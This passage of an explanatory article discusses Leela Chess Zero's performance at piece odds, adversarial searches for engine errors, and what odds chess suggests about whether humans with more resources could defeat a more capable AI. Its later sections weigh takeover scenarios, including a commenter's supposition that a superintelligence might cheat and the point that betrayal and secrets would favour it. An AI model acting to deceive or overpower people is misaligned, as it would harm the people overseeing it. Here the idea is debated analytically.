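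But search-contempt favours errors that a short search makes and a longer search corrects, such as the pawn push to d6 in one of Joshi's self-play games. If the longer search is also wrong, the method does not steer games toward the position. The final position of Komodo's first game with Nakamura may have been one that a longer search also misjudges, since the engine's evaluation still showed an advantage against a fortress it could not break. Restrepo's blocked positions are another likely example.

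An attacker also looks for the worst errors, which may be very rare in ordinary play. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many failures when they replaced random sampling with a program that bred positions to make Leela's evaluations disagree, even with Leela searching 1,600 nodes, the strongest version in that test. Retraining on one set of errors could leave others in place or create new ones. A fair test of Joshi's suggestion would therefore need a new attack on the retrained network, as well as a check that it had learned the old positions.

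### The argument about AI with fewer resources

Some writers have used odds chess to argue about whether a very capable AI could defeat people who have far more resources. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave a missing queen as an example of a disadvantage that no amount of skill could overcome. It rated AlphaZero at about 3500 Elo and valued a pawn at about 200 Elo points, and concluded that AlphaZero without its queen would play at about 1500 and lose easily to a grandmaster.

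*When do brains beat brawn in chess* reached a similar conclusion from an amateur's games against Stockfish 14. The amateur, whose FIDE strength was about 1100, won nine out of ten games at queen odds, mostly by avoiding blunders and trading pieces. Rook odds were much harder, and the amateur needed about 50 games to get a win. The post concluded that humans with a large enough advantage in resources might defeat a more intelligent AI, especially if they discovered its plans early.

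Leela's results weaken the evidence from Stockfish, which showed only what an engine could do without suitable preparation. In late 2024, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated the queen-odds bot's performance at between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time control. The amateur who scored 90% against Stockfish had a Lichess rapid rating of 1600. Against an opponent rated 2000, the bottom of the bot's range, the Elo formula predicts that a 1600-rated player would score about 9%.

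*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* draws the opposite lesson, that playing Leela can correct the intuition that structural advantages usually outweigh differences in intelligence. The post plots the bot's results by handicap and by the human's rating, but warns that they probably overstate Leela's strength. People tend to keep trying a handicap while they are losing, then stop or choose a harder one once they start winning. Many also copy Leela's fast play, and some resign early because the games are unrated.

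The strongest objection is that Leela does much worse in slow games. At rook odds, it performed nearly 600 points worse in Jerusalem, where players had 90 minutes, than in blitz against elite grandmasters. At queen odds, Kaufman expected the 2024 bot to play at about 2000 in three-minute games but only about 1500 in classical chess, the same figure as in the earlier post. Since then the team has gained perhaps 350 points from a special network, search-contempt and the larger BT4 network. Even if all of that carried over to slow games, the bot would reach only about 1850, and a grandmaster would still win easily. Leela's skill makes up for a missing queen mainly when the opponent is short of time or well below master strength.

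With fewer pieces, Leela also has fewer ways to use that skill. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played only about 15 normal games of chess, took about ten attempts to beat Leela when it played without its bishops and knights. The commenter said that after a few trades, Leela had so few possible moves that it was easy to check each one for danger.

Chess also differs from a real conflict because both players see the whole board, and neither can add pieces or change the rules. In *Can you offer more explanation for*, a LessWrong commenter argued that a narrow engine in such a setting gives at most a lower limit on what a superintelligence could do, since a superintelligence might cheat. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side. But it points out that humans could have a much larger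 advantage than an extra queen, for example if the AI still depended on them for electricity and hardware.

Leela also had an advantage that an AI in a real conflict might lack. Its networks practised playing with their handicaps in hundreds of thousands of games against imitations of the people they would face, and the developers could adjust the search after every defeat. Stockfish had no such practice and lost at queen odds to a player rated about 1100.
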